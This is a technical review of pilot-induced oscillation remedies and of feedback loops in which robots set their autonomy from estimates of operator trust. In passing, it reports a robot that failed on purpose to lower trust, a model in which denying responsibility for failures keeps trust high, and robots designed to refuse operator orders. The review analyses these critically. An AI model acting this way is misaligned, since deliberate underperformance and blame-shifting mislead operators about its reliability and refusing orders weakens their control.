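4. Below a set frequency, a suppression factor *K* stays at 1. Above it, *K* falls steadily to a minimum of 0.1.
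5. The computer uses *K* in the stick law, where δ is the stick's deflection in inches:

command = (0.35 + 0.134 · K · |δ|) · δ

*K* affects only the term that makes the command grow faster than the stick deflection. When *K* drops from 1 to 0.1, the command from a 1-inch deflection falls by a quarter, and the command from a 4-inch deflection falls by more than half. The filter therefore mostly undoes command gain shaping, leaving the command nearly proportional to deflection.

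Calspan tested several filter settings in June 1981 in an NT-33, a jet trainer that could imitate other aircraft. Three pilots made 40 evaluations. In each approach, they corrected a sideways offset late and aimed for a marked touchdown zone. One of the pilots, Tom McMurtry, had also flown the F-8 delay tests. The pilots did not know which aircraft the NT-33 was imitating or whether it had a filter. The table gives their Cooper-Harper ratings for the filters that started suppressing at the lowest frequencies. A stronger filter is one whose *K* fell more steeply.

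| Simulated aircraft | No filter | Weak filter | Medium filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good handling | 2, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Same, with 0.09 s of added delay | 6, 5 | 5 | 5 | Not flown |
| Same, with 0.14 s of added delay | 9, 9 | 7, 8 | 6, 7, 5, 9 | 4, 5 |
| Same, with a slow first response | 7, 8, 7 | 10 | 6, 8, 8 | 8 |

The strong filter changed the aircraft with 0.14 seconds of delay from barely controllable to reasonably good, and the aircraft's ratings for PIO tendency fell to 2. But the filter did not help the aircraft whose initial response was already slow. Bailey and Smith thought the loss of control power outweighed any benefit in that case. The one pilot who flew that aircraft with the weak filter rated it uncontrollable.

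Recordings of the successful landings also complicate the result, because they show *K* at its minimum for almost the whole time before touchdown. The filter was hardly adapting, so the pilots were in effect flying an aircraft with a gentler, straighter stick law. When Calspan tried to get the same benefit by halving the gain at every deflection, McMurtry still rated the aircraft 9. Halving the gain weakens small corrections more than the filter does. The filter's benefit may therefore have come from removing the steep part of the stick law while keeping most of the response near center, but one evaluation is too little to settle this.

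The medium filter did adapt, and it behaved erratically. One pilot unknowingly flew it twice with the same aircraft, rating it 5 and then 9. The gain kept changing while the pilot made the final corrections before touchdown, much as it did in NASA's later adaptive controllers.

Pilots particularly notice such changes during landing because they hold the stick back to slow the descent. If the stick is 3 inches back when *K* falls from 1 to 0.1, the command drops by almost half even though the pilot has not moved the stick. After landing the good aircraft with the strong filter, one pilot said it felt as if the "bottom fell out right at the end". Another suggested that the filter would be less noticeable in refueling, where the stick stays near center.

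Calspan also tried a filter that responded only to stick speed, but it brought no improvement. Two of its five evaluations ended in a rating of 10. In one of these, the filter never became active, so the pilot was flying the delayed aircraft without it.

NASA put its filter in the Shuttle and removed it after other changes to the control system. Klyde and Mitchell found no published report of another pitch PIO on the Shuttle after 1977. This is weak evidence that the filter worked, because NASA had also changed other parts of the system and stopped making the touchdown spot the priority in landing.

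### Making a slow surface turn around in time

The simplest protection against rate limiting is a control surface fast enough never to reach its rate limit, but faster surfaces need more hydraulic power. According to Craun and colleagues, the designers of a proposed blended-wing-body airliner with large control surfaces expected to need more power than current engines could supply.

Software can remove much of the lag without making the surface faster. When the command reverses, an ordinary rate-limited surface keeps moving in its original direction until the two meet. If software reversed the surface as soon as the command reversed, the two would peak together. At three times the onset frequency, this would remove nearly all of the 58 degrees of added lag, though the surface would still produce only about 42 percent of the commanded movement.

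The US Navy patented a limiter that reverses a control surface if it is moving at top speed opposite to its command. Klyde and Mitchell report that a similar design was sensitive to noise when NASA tested it in flight. It also tended to leave the surface offset from where the pilot wanted it, because the surface turned back before completing its movement. Engineers could fix most of these problems by making the software more complex.

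After the JAS 39 accidents, Saab developed a limiter that uses filtered feedback to reverse the surface almost at once. A separate path lets the rapid part of the command bypass this correction. The filter adds some delay, but Saab approved the design for production aircraft after simulator and flight tests. Germany's aerospace research center, DLR, took a simpler approach, shrinking each command until the surface could follow it. DLR demonstrated this method in flight, but it gives the pilot a smaller response. Klyde and Mitchell call all such filters a "patch" on an aircraft that still has the original deficiency.

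Aircraft with many control surfaces need a further step, control allocation, in which a computer decides how far to move each surface to produce the rotation that the control system wants. NASA's CAPIO system changes what the computer tries to achieve. In simplified form, for rotation in one direction, it chooses surface movements that minimize:

W_P · (a − a_d)² + W_D · (rate of change of a − rate of change of a_d)² + ε · u²

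Here *a_d* is the desired rotational acceleration, *a* is the acceleration the surfaces are expected to produce, and *u* is how far they move. The weights W_P and W_D set the importance of matching the desired acceleration's size and its direction of change, respectively. The small last term discourages unnecessary movement.

Suppose the desired acceleration has peaked at 10 units and started to fall, while slow control surfaces have produced only 6. An ordinary allocator keeps increasing the acceleration to close the gap. With enough weight on W_D, CAPIO starts reducing it, so the aircraft begins to respond to the pilot's reversal, but the error in the size of the acceleration is larger.

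CAPIO normally sets W_D to zero and switches it on when it detects too much lag. It measures the lag by timing the peaks of the desired and achieved signals, treating the interval between two successive peaks in the desired signal as half a cycle. If those peaks are 1 second apart and the achieved signal peaks 0.3 seconds late, the lag is 54 degrees. The allocator can detect only this lag, not the other delays that the pilot experiences.

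Craun and colleagues tested CAPIO with pilots in a large moving simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. They found that it made the oscillations caused by rate limiting shorter and less severe but did not eliminate them. CAPIO also requires the computer to solve an optimization problem every time it updates the controls. Leonard found that the solver worked reliably enough for three weeks of piloted runs. Its results were excellent in the vast majority of updates but deficient in some.

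CAPIO is meant to let designers use slower control surfaces, which could cancel out its safety benefit. Craun, Acosta and colleagues illustrate the risk in *Boundary Avoidance Tracking for Instigating Pilot Induced Oscillations*. Their task required pilots to stay between limits, and it caused PIOs in 42 percent of cases with the normal aircraft and 91 percent with slower actuators.

### Letting the pilot feel the limit

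A pilot who could feel the control surfaces falling behind the stick might ease off before an oscillation grew. Older hydraulic valves gave this warning by accident. The National Research Council notes that designers could recreate it in fly-by-wire aircraft by making the stick reflect the surfaces' actual position.

The useful signal is the gap between a control surface's commanded and actual positions. If a surface that can move at most 40 degrees per second is commanded to swing 15 degrees either way at 5 rad/s, the gap reaches about 9 degrees. The old valves seldom let it exceed about 2 degrees. A motor that pushed back in proportion to the gap would restore some of the old valves' resistance.

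Systems Technology, Inc., Klyde's employer, developed this idea as the "Smart-Cue", along with a "Smart-Gain" that reduces the pilot's commands. Its engineers flew both in approach and landing tests published in 2009. In *Use of Active Inceptor Cueing to Mitigate Pilot-Vehicle System Loss of Control*, Klyde, Liang and colleagues (2012) present stick-force cues as a way to reduce loss of control. They attribute these oscillations to the airframe and flight control system, despite the implication that the pilot is at fault.

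A cue felt through the stick leaves the decision with the pilot, who may know about an obstacle missing from the computer's data. But it works only if the pilot eases off in response, and people tend to push harder under stress. The stick also needs motors, which add weight and can fail. A cue based on surface position does not reveal an oscillation caused by delay elsewhere, since the surfaces may still be following their commands.

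### Getting the fix to the crew

On 27 April 1995, a Northwest Airlines Airbus A320 was approaching Washington National Airport in winds gusting to 25 knots. At 140 feet, it began rolling up to about 15 degrees to each side. The captain made 12 large, rapid sidestick movements, most of them as far as the stick would go. After about 12 seconds, with the aircraft below 50 feet, the crew abandoned the landing. The rolling lasted 30 seconds in all. The aircraft later landed safely, and nobody was hurt.

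The captain reported that the aircraft had rolled 30 degrees by itself. The flight recorder showed that the control surfaces had worked normally, and the US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the event was consistent with a PIO.

Airbus already knew about the problem. About ten other A320s had been through similar incidents, all while landing in gusty wind with the flaps partly extended, the setting the Washington crew was using to reduce noise. Airbus had first advised crews to extend the flaps fully in turbulence, and had then written new software that made the aircraft less sensitive to sideways stick movements.

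The National Research Council committee traced how this remedy failed to reach Northwest's pilots. Airbus distributed the information widely, but its service bulletin did not make clear that the software significantly improved the aircraft's handling. Neither the French nor the American regulator made the change mandatory. Some airlines, especially in Europe, installed the software and passed on the advice. Northwest did neither, so its pilots did not know that full flaps were safer in those conditions.

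After the incident, Northwest installed the software on all its A320s, and the change later became mandatory. By the time the committee wrote in 1997, operators had reported no further problems. That was a short period, and the C-17 had also gone several years without trouble after its first correction.

The committee found that incidents without injury or damage often escape official scrutiny. Manufacturers tend to treat what they know about an aircraft's PIO tendencies as proprietary, which makes it harder for others to learn from that knowledge. The Federal Aviation Administration had no training to make people aware of PIO. Committee members who had experienced PIO in an aircraft built to simulate other aircraft thought test pilots and engineers should experience it the same way, and doubted that a ground simulator would make as strong an impression.

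## How does a robot that allocates control by trust form a loop with its operator?

A robot that sets its share of control based on an estimate of its operator's trust forms a feedback loop with the operator, because the operator's trust depends partly on how the robot behaves. One trip around this loop usually takes seconds or minutes, whereas a pilot in a severe oscillation may reverse the stick every second.

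Trust, reliance and the trust estimate are easy to confuse. *When To Seek Help* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) uses an older definition of trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty. Reliance is the operator's action, either leaving the robot to work or taking over. The trust estimate is a number that the robot's software calculates from the operator's reliance and other evidence.

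Some researchers treat reliance as a measure of trust. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) did so in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* by recording how people divided control between themselves and a robot that could also navigate by itself. The measure is convenient, but operators may let a robot they distrust navigate by itself because the task is easy or because something else needs their attention.

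Designers want robots to take the operator's trust into account because both too little and too much trust cause problems. *Tele-Traversability* (2026), a paper on remotely driven ground robots, links distrust to frequent overrides and disuse, and excessive trust to uncritical reliance on automation that may be wrong.

### Once around the loop

Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, represent the operator and the robot as a closed loop with a communication channel in each direction. With an allocation rule added, one trip goes like this:

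1. The robot acts at its current level of autonomy and succeeds or fails.
2. The operator compares the result with what they expected, and their trust rises or falls.
3. The operator leaves the robot alone, gives it an instruction or takes over.
4. The robot updates its trust estimate from what the operator did and how the task went.
5. The robot's allocation rule turns the new estimate into a new level of autonomy.
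6. At the new level, the robot makes more or fewer decisions itself, which changes what the operator sees next.

Both channels can delay information. In Williams and colleagues' design, the robot reports its progress only when that progress differs noticeably from what it last reported, and the operator intervenes only occasionally.

The last step can strengthen the original change in trust. *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust* (2024) found that people who guided a robot along a path from a distance trusted it more when it had more autonomy, even though they had less control. They also followed the path more accurately with more autonomy, and those who struggled with the path trusted the robot less, so participants were probably judging the robot by the results. If such a robot gained autonomy whenever trust rose, better tracking would raise trust again. If a robot performed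 worse on its own, the extra autonomy would instead cause failures that lower trust.

### How trust changes

Many trust models go back to process-control experiments that John Lee and Neville Moray published in 1992 and 1994. People ran a simulated plant that they could control by hand or leave to automation, and rated their trust as faults occurred. *Trust-based Multi-Robot Symbolic Motion Planning with a Human-in-the-Loop* (2018) describes the resulting model as one that predicts trust from its previous value, performance and faults. In simplified form:

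T[n+1] = φ·T[n] + a·P[n] − b·F[n]

Here *T* is trust, *P* is performance, *F* is the size of any fault, and φ is the share of trust that carries over from one step to the next. A fault lowers trust at once, and the loss then fades. If φ is 0.8, about half of the loss remains after three steps.

The 1994 work added self-confidence as a factor. People tended to take over when their confidence in their own control exceeded their trust in the automation. Two operators who trust the automation equally can therefore behave in opposite ways, and a robot that observes only their behavior may misjudge one operator's trust.

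Self-confidence also changes during the interaction. *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (2021) reports on operators working with a robot when either could switch control. Between the first and last measurements, the operators' average trust in the robot rose from 4.6 to 4.9, while their trust in themselves rose from 3.75 to 4.5. If the two scales are comparable, the operators ended closer to the point of taking over even though they trusted the robot more, because their trust in themselves had risen further.

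Gao and Lee's 2006 model gives reliance inertia. The operator's preference for automation moves only gradually toward the difference between trust and self-confidence, *S*:

preference[n+1] = (1 − s)·preference[n] + s·(T[n] − S[n])

The operator switches between manual and automatic control only when the preference crosses a threshold. If *s* is 0.2, the preference moves about two thirds of the way to its new level in the five steps after a sudden change. An operator's trust can therefore fall well before they take over, and a robot that relies on the takeover to detect the change will detect it late.

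Williams and colleagues allow trust to respond differently to good and bad news. Their equation for most of the trust range is:

T[k+1] = A·T[k] + B·P[k] + G

*A*, *B* and *G* take one set of values when recent performance is below expectation and another when it is not. Performance here is the recent success rate minus a baseline calculated from the average since the start. Other versions of the equation keep trust between 0 and 100 percent.

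The researchers fitted the model to data from 51 people who each supervised a simulated formation of robots searching for 30 survivors. A narrow formation detected survivors better but moved more slowly, and the supervisor could change its width at any time. Supervisors reported each rise or fall in their trust in steps of 5 percentage points and solved subtraction problems between reports. The simulation paused if they had reported nothing for 45 seconds.

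The fitted models fell into three groups, which Williams and colleagues call ambivalent (59 percent of people), pessimistic (33 percent) and optimistic (8 percent). In the pessimistic group, the coefficients for performance were negative, so the model predicts slightly less trust when the robots do better than expected. The rate of finding survivors may simply have been a poor measure of what these people were judging. But a robot programmed to assume that trust always rises with performance would have wrongly predicted how trust changed in a third of its supervisors.

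Operators also changed between sessions. In the second session, the pessimistic and optimistic group models had smaller worst-case errors than models fitted to each person in the first session. Williams and colleagues attribute this to people responding differently the second time, so a robot that measures its operator once and then relies on the result may later predict that person's responses poorly.

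This system does not yet allocate anything. Williams and colleagues plan to use the trust estimate to adjust the robots' goals and guide the supervisor's trust toward an appropriate level. They required the trust equation to be stable by itself, but it may not be stable once the robots react to the estimate.

### What recent systems do with trust

A robot can respond to low trust by giving up control or by trying to raise that trust. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) proposes rules for giving up control. An unreliable drone that its team distrusts should move to a lower level of autonomy near civilians, and the drone itself should hand back control if necessary. A slow rover that its team trusts might have full autonomy while mapping an empty building. Under these rules, the operator would take over just when a mistake could do the most harm.

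*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) shows how a robot might try to raise trust instead. Its model has two states, high and low trust. A successful delivery always keeps high trust high and raises low trust to high with probability 0.21. After a failure, a long explanation keeps high trust high with probability 0.74 and raises low trust to high with probability 0.1. Denying responsibility keeps high trust high with probability 0.88 but never raises low trust. A robot programmed only to keep its operator's trust high would therefore deny responsibility for its failures, and the operator would misjudge how reliable it is.

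*Adjust for Trust* (2025) starts from the finding that people with very high or very low trust in an AI assistant rely on it inappropriately. Users report their trust after each interaction, and the assistant adjusts how it presents its next recommendation, for instance by adding supporting information when trust is low. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) gives a similar choice to a self-driving car that merges alongside a human driver. One version favors trust, another favors influence over the driver, and a third adjusts the balance between the two.

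Other designers leave trust out. In *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026), the robot's share of control, *w*, depends on three numbers: its confidence about what the operator wants (α), its confidence that it can do it (β), and how far the two sides' commands disagree (δ, from 0 to 1):

w = σ[κ(α·β − τ) − δ]

The function σ keeps the robot's share of control, *w*, between 0 and 1, τ sets the midpoint, and κ sets how steeply control shifts with confidence. The robot carries out *w* times its own command plus (1 − *w*) times the operator's. At the midpoint, the robot has half the control if the two agree completely and 27 percent if they disagree completely. An operator who opposes the robot's command therefore gains control at the next command, without the robot having to infer the reason.

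In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), the robot decides when to ask for help based on its progress and the operator's likely expertise. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025), users set the robot's share of control and can change it at any time, so the loop includes no estimate of their attitude.

Earlier systems did include trust. OPTIMo, which Xu and Dudek published in 2015, infers the operator's trust during the task. *Trust-Aware Planning* (2021) lists OPTIMo's inputs as success or failure, whether the operator intervened, reported changes in trust, and occasional trust ratings. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020), the trust estimate determines how much information the machine shows rather than how much control it takes.

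*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) describes a table-clearing robot that chose its actions partly for their effect on trust. In experiments with 201 people in simulation and 20 with a real robot, it built trust by moving low-risk objects first. It also sometimes failed on purpose to reduce trust, because too much trust would have hurt the team's performance. These deliberate failures gave the operator false evidence about the robot's ability.

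### A rescue team that matches autonomy to trust

*Trust-Preserved Human-Robot Shared Autonomy enabled by Bayesian Relational Event Modeling* (Li and Zhang, 2023) ties autonomy to trust most directly. In the study's computer game, one person and two robots rescue earthquake victims before a gas leak causes an explosion. Only the robots can detect the gas, and only the person can treat the injured. The person can ask a robot what it is doing or order it to a building, but the robot may refuse if it has other priorities.

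Li and Zhang define autonomy as the probability that a robot refuses an order that conflicts with its own reasoning. At an autonomy of 0.9, the robot obeys one such order in ten.

The robots infer trust only from the timing and type of messages. The model assumes that each type of message has a rate:

rate = λ₀ · exp(θ₁S₁ + θ₂S₂ + …)

The quantities *S* include how often someone has sent such a message before, how often the other side has sent one, and trust. Each θ measures how strongly one of these quantities affects the rate. If θ for trust were −0.2, a person with a trust of 3 out of 10 would send orders 2.2 times as often as a person with a trust of 7.

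Before the mission, each person plays practice games with one robot at an autonomy of 0.9 and another at 0.1, and rates their trust in each. The software uses these games to find that person's θ values. During the mission, it uses Bayes' rule to update its estimate of the person's trust after each observation interval. The new probability of each trust level is proportional to its old probability multiplied by how likely the latest messages are at that level.

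In settled periods, the robot sets its autonomy in proportion to the person's estimated trust. When trust is low at the start, or falls after a bad decision, the robot explains itself or reassures the person instead of simply giving up autonomy.

Sixteen students played under this scheme and under a baseline in which autonomy stayed fixed at the level of trust they had reported after practice. With the adaptive scheme, teams avoided the explosion in almost every game, significantly more often than with the baseline, and the students sent fewer orders. Successful missions took about as long under both. All 16 students preferred the adaptive scheme, although two wanted a way to override the robots.

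These results favor the adaptive robots but do not isolate the effect of matching autonomy to trust, because those robots also gave explanations, which could have prevented explosions by telling the person about the gas. The baseline was also weak, because people began with little trust and its robots kept obeying them throughout a game in which only the robots could sense the main danger.

The robots' behavior also affects the evidence they use to estimate trust. If a robot refuses an order, the person may repeat it, and the extra messages may lower the model's estimate of that person's trust. The robot then becomes more obedient, so the person has less reason to send messages, and the estimate can recover even if the person's opinion of the robot has not changed. Including the other side's messages in the rate equation may correct for some of this, but Li and Zhang did not test how much.

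### A robot that asks for help when trust is low

Mangalindan and colleagues report enough numbers to follow the loop step by step. Their simulated robot collects objects from grocery shelves while a person watches through several cameras. For each object, the robot either tries alone or asks the person to collect it using a joystick. The person can interrupt the robot's attempt. The team gains 3 points for a success, loses 4 for a failure, gains 1 when the robot asks for help, and gets none when the person interrupts. Working alone, the robot succeeds with 97 percent of easy objects and 75 percent of hard ones, which have obstacles in the way.

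In the first experiment, the robot asked for help at random. From the behavior of 33 students, the researchers estimated how events change a hidden trust state that is either high or low:

| Event | Chance that high trust stays high | Chance that low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Success, easy object | 1 | 0 |
| Success, hard object | 1 | 0.64 |
| Failure or interruption, easy object | 0.29 | 0 |
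| Failure or interruption, hard object | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Request for help, easy object | 1 | 0 |
| Request for help, hard object | 1 | 0.13 |

The trust estimate, *b*, is the probability that trust is high. After each object, the robot multiplies *b* by the first number and 1 − *b* by the second, and adds the results. The researchers calculated the policy that would score the most points over time. Under this policy, the robot never asks for help with easy objects, and asks for help with hard ones unless *b* is above about 0.73.

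Suppose the estimate starts at 0.82, the average for a new operator. The robot fails with a hard object, and the estimate becomes 0.67 × 0.82 + 0.12 × 0.18 = 0.57. The robot then asks for help with hard objects. Each request raises the estimate a little. It reaches 0.75 after the fourth request, so the robot tries the next hard object alone. Success would raise the estimate to 0.91. Another failure would start a new series of requests, because even an estimate of 1 falls to 0.67 after one failure.

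An interruption has the same effect as a failure, whether or not the robot would have failed. While the robot is asking for help, it cannot show that it can handle hard objects, and success with easy ones does not change its estimate of the operator's trust. Recovery then depends entirely on the estimated effect of requests on trust, which the last row of the table gives as 0.13 with a standard error of 0.17. If requests do not restore trust, the robot's estimate will rise while the operator's trust stays low. If the researchers had set this effect to zero, the robot would never have tried a hard object again.

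The second experiment compared this policy with one that ignored trust and never asked for help. Eighteen participants with usable data worked with both policies, collecting 40 objects each time. Their median score was 84 with the trust-based policy and 69 with the other, and they reported more trust in the robot that asked for help.

The 15-point difference in scores is surprisingly large, because the model's probabilities imply that even a change from constantly low to constantly high trust would add only about 14 points on average. Some of the difference is therefore probably due to chance or to behavior that the model leaves out. The trust-based policy may still be better, but we can't tell from the experiment by how much.

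The estimate agreed with people's own ratings of their trust, at least in the middle and upper parts of the scale. Nobody in the first experiment chose any of the three lowest ratings, so the estimate's accuracy at very low trust is unknown.

### The operator learns the robot's policy

People can grant a machine more autonomy and intervene more often at the same time. Users of Claude Code, a software agent that writes and runs code, decide how much it may do without their approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent among users with about 750. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic explains that experienced users stop checking every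 action and step in when something goes wrong. The figures compare users with different amounts of experience, so some of the difference may reflect who keeps using the product. Approval is also an unclear sign of trust, since users approve 97 percent of permission requests but reject 39 percent of proposed plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A robot that treated every intervention as distrust would misread such users, and it could also misread operators who had learned how it allocates control. Mangalindan and colleagues measured trust while a robot asked for help at random, then applied the results to a robot that asked after failures and interruptions. Operators who noticed this pattern might think a request meant recent trouble rather than caution, or might interrupt on purpose to make the robot ask. Li and Zhang similarly measured people's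 messaging habits with robots whose autonomy was fixed.

*Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024) adds the operator's engagement in a second task to the model. To plan the robot's requests for assistance, it replaces the operator's uncertain reactions with their expected values, so that the robot's action is the only input. This simplifies planning but does not account for an operator who works out the robot's plan.

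The table compares these designs with one from *Toward Adaptive Cooperation* (Varga, 2024). That design does not use trust, but it keeps measuring how the human adapts.

| Design | When the machine updates | What it adjusts | Stability of the joint loop | Human adaptation to its policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Not yet connected to the robots | Nothing yet | Trust equation only | Not modeled |
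| Li and Zhang | After each observation interval | How often it refuses orders | Not analyzed | Not modeled |
| Mangalindan and colleagues | After each object | Whether it asks for help | Not analyzed | Not modeled |
| Varga | At each measurement | How strongly it corrects errors | Checked at each step | Re-estimated continuously |

Control engineers have analyzed stability in other forms of shared control, usually by making an assumption about the human. Terunuma, Nakamura and Hatanaka (2026), in *Passivity-based Semi-autonomous Rotational Motion Navigation for Rigid-body Networks*, prove that a person and a group of robots are stable together if the person behaves as a passive system (roughly, one that does not add energy to the loop). They also fitted a model to a human operator to examine whether this assumption holds. *SoftNash* (2025), which describes a hand controller that gently guides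 its user, assumes the person always corrects errors in the same proportion. The softer the guidance, the more stability depends on that person.

Varga starts from the problem that engineers cannot design the automation until they know what the human is trying to achieve, but the human's behavior changes once the automation is there. During operation, the proposed software repeatedly estimates how strongly the human and the automation are each correcting errors, infers what the human is trying to achieve, and recalculates the automation's corrections to suit. In one simulation, the human's strongest correction suddenly drops from 3.16 to 0.72, and the automation has to adjust.

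The estimate gives old measurements less and less weight. If that weight falls too slowly, the estimate misses changes in the human, and if it falls too quickly, the estimate may never settle. Varga recognizes that this adaptation adds another feedback loop and therefore calls for a stability check at every step. The check calculates whether a small disturbance would die away if the human and the automation both kept their current settings. The check is useful, but a system can pass it at every step and still become unstable if the settings change quickly enough.

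## Which lessons carry over to trust-based autonomy allocation?

Few researchers have compared pilot-induced oscillation with the way people and automation share decisions, and apparently nobody has applied the comparison to trust. *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013) comes closest. Jagacinski's part of the article describes operating an automated system as a sequence of decisions, each of which sets the context for the next. Control engineers usually ask whether the whole sequence reaches a good state and stays there, rather than whether each decision was right. Jagacinski cites the National Research Council committee's work on aircraft-pilot coupling as an example, and suggests using the same ideas in debates about technology policy. His part of the article also describes the 2008 US housing crash as an instability that people failed to control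 in time.

That is a reason to study an operator and a robot as one loop, but it doesn't settle what corresponds to gain or delay when the loop includes trust. The table gives one way to match the parts.

| Aircraft | Trust loop | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot gain | How strongly trust reacts to the wrong level of autonomy, multiplied by how strongly the robot reacts to trust | Fairly well, but the operator and the robot each supply part of it |
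| Effective delay | Time from a change in autonomy to the robot's response to the resulting change in trust | Well |
| Rate limit | A cap on how fast autonomy can change | Well, if the designer sets one |
| Command gain shaping | A rule that cuts autonomy disproportionately after a large fall in trust | Partly, because people also react more strongly to failure than to success |
| Trigger | A failure, a refused order, or an intervention that the robot misreads | Well |
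| Silent mode change | The robot changes its autonomy without telling the operator | Very well |

The shared gain matters in practice because an operator can't easily choose to be less bothered by a robot's mistakes, whereas a pilot can choose to make smaller corrections.

### A minimal trust loop

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows when such a loop would oscillate. Let *a* be the robot's autonomy minus the level that the operator accepts. The model makes two assumptions:

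- The operator's trust falls while autonomy is above the accepted level and recovers while it is below, at a rate proportional to the difference.
- The robot sets its autonomy in proportion to its trust estimate, which lags behind the operator's trust by a time τ.

Li and Zhang use the same allocation rule in settled periods. Together, the two assumptions give:

da/dt = −k · a(t − τ)

Here *k* combines how fast trust changes for a given excess of autonomy with how far the robot changes its autonomy for a given change in trust. This is the crossover model with *k* in place of ω_c, so the limits are the same. A robot that averaged the operator's interventions over the last two minutes would have a delay of about 60 seconds. With that delay, the model behaves as follows:

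| k, per minute | k·τ | After a disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.37 | Up to 0.37 | Autonomy returns to the accepted level without overshooting |
| 1 | 1 | It swings every 4.7 minutes, and each swing is about a fifth the size of the last |
| 1.57 | 1.57 | It swings every 4 minutes at a constant size |
| 2 | 2 | It swings every 3.8 minutes, and each swing is almost twice the size of the last |

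With a *k* of 2, the swings grow until autonomy reaches the ends of its range. The robot then cycles from one extreme to the other and back about every four minutes. A *k* of 2 may seem reasonable to a designer because it means that the robot and operator together would remove an excess in half a minute if they kept correcting at their initial rate.

A small change to the allocation rule makes the loop much less stable. If the robot keeps raising its autonomy while its trust estimate is above a target, and keeps lowering it while the estimate is below, autonomy and trust both accumulate, so the loop contains two integrations. Any delay then makes the swings grow, as it does when a pilot controls acceleration by reacting only to the error. "Move up one level after every good interval" is a rule of this kind. In models where part of each change in trust fades by itself, such as those based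 on Lee and Moray's experiments, the loop regains some stability, but only if the robot reacts weakly enough.

### When more autonomy earns more trust

The model assumes that extra autonomy lowers trust. If extra autonomy raises trust instead, the minus sign in the equation becomes a plus, and the loop produces what aviation calls a divergence instead of an oscillation. A robot that starts slightly above the balance point gains trust and autonomy until it has full control, while one that starts slightly below loses both until it has no autonomy. With a *k* of 1 per minute and a 60-second delay, the deviation doubles about every 1.2 minutes. Shortening the delay, the standard cure for an oscillation, makes the divergence faster.

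Whether more autonomy raises or lowers trust depends mostly on how well the robot uses it. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reviews experiments in which trust rose after automation succeeded and fell by a larger amount after it failed. More autonomy should therefore raise trust while the robot handles the extra decisions better than the operator expected, and lower trust once it handles them worse.

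*Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025) describes how trust in an autonomous system rose and fell during test flights of an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot. Trust grew slowly during long stretches of cruise, when the system flew more smoothly and precisely than the test pilot. It fell on flights with rollercoaster-like maneuvers, which the team needed to measure how the aircraft responded. The paper suggests that physical stress and a reduced sense of control were responsible, so automation can lose trust without performing badly.

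Mangalindan and colleagues' estimates for their shelf-picking robot imply that autonomy builds trust when trust is low and puts it at risk when trust is high. The robot succeeds in 75 percent of its attempts to pick a hard object alone. If the operator's trust is low and the operator doesn't interrupt, an attempt turns it high with probability 0.75 × 0.64 + 0.25 × 0.12 = 0.51, compared with 0.13 for a request for help. If trust is already high, an attempt keeps it high with probability 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.67 = 0.92, but a request keeps it high every time. The figure of 0.13 is very uncertain, but an attempt would still be more likely than a request to turn low trust high if the true value were twice as large.

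A robot that matches its autonomy to trust will therefore tend to get stuck at low autonomy. When trust is low, it gives up autonomy and loses its best chance of earning trust back. Li and Zhang warn that their own simple matching rule can leave a distrusted robot unused or micromanaged, which wastes its abilities and adds to everyone's workload. A successful robot, by contrast, gains autonomy until it takes on decisions that it handles badly or that the operator wants to keep. More autonomy then lowers trust instead of raising it, which makes oscillation possible.

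People lose trust in automation faster than they regain it because they react more strongly to failure. *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* reports that in an earlier experiment by Desai and colleagues, operators took longer to return to autonomy after it became reliable again than they had taken to leave it. People can also lose trust completely. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) mentions a pilot who thought that one mistake by an automatic ground collision avoidance system would probably make pilots turn it off. That was one person's prediction, but a system can't regain trust through its performance while it is turned off.

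### An experiment that reversed the feedback

The most direct test of the sign used brain activity instead of trust. *A Psychophysiological Assessment of the Efficacy of Event-Related Potentials and Electroencephalogram* (Prinzel, 1998) used a system developed by Alan Pope and colleagues at NASA. The system switched a tracking task between manual and automatic control based on the electrical activity of the person's brain, used as a measure of engagement. It averaged this activity over 20 seconds and updated the average every 2 seconds.

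Under negative feedback, the computer gave the person the task when their engagement was below their baseline and took it away when engagement was above. This should push engagement back toward the baseline. Under positive feedback, the computer did the reverse.

Twelve people completed one 16-minute trial under negative feedback and another under positive feedback. On average, the task changed hands 69 times under negative feedback, about every 14 seconds, and 51 times under positive feedback, about every 19 seconds. In the minimal model, positive feedback would have locked the task in one mode, but this didn't happen in the trials, probably because engagement varies for many reasons besides who is doing the task. A trust loop with the reversed sign might also wander between extremes instead of staying at one.

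People tracked more accurately and reported less workload under negative feedback, even though it caused more switches. The switching helped only when it followed the person's own state. Prinzel gave twelve other people the same sequences of switches, unconnected to their own brain activity, and their average tracking error was 11.1, compared with 8.6 for the original group. A third group, which received a similar number of switches at random times, averaged 10.5.

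In *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation*, Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995) alternated a tracking task between pilot and computer on a fixed schedule. Prinzel reports that the six pilots tracked best with the shortest cycle, 15 seconds. Frequent changes of control therefore don't reliably indicate an unstable loop. It is more useful to check whether the swings grow and whether task performance suffers, much as Klyde does for pilots.

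### Oscillations seen so far

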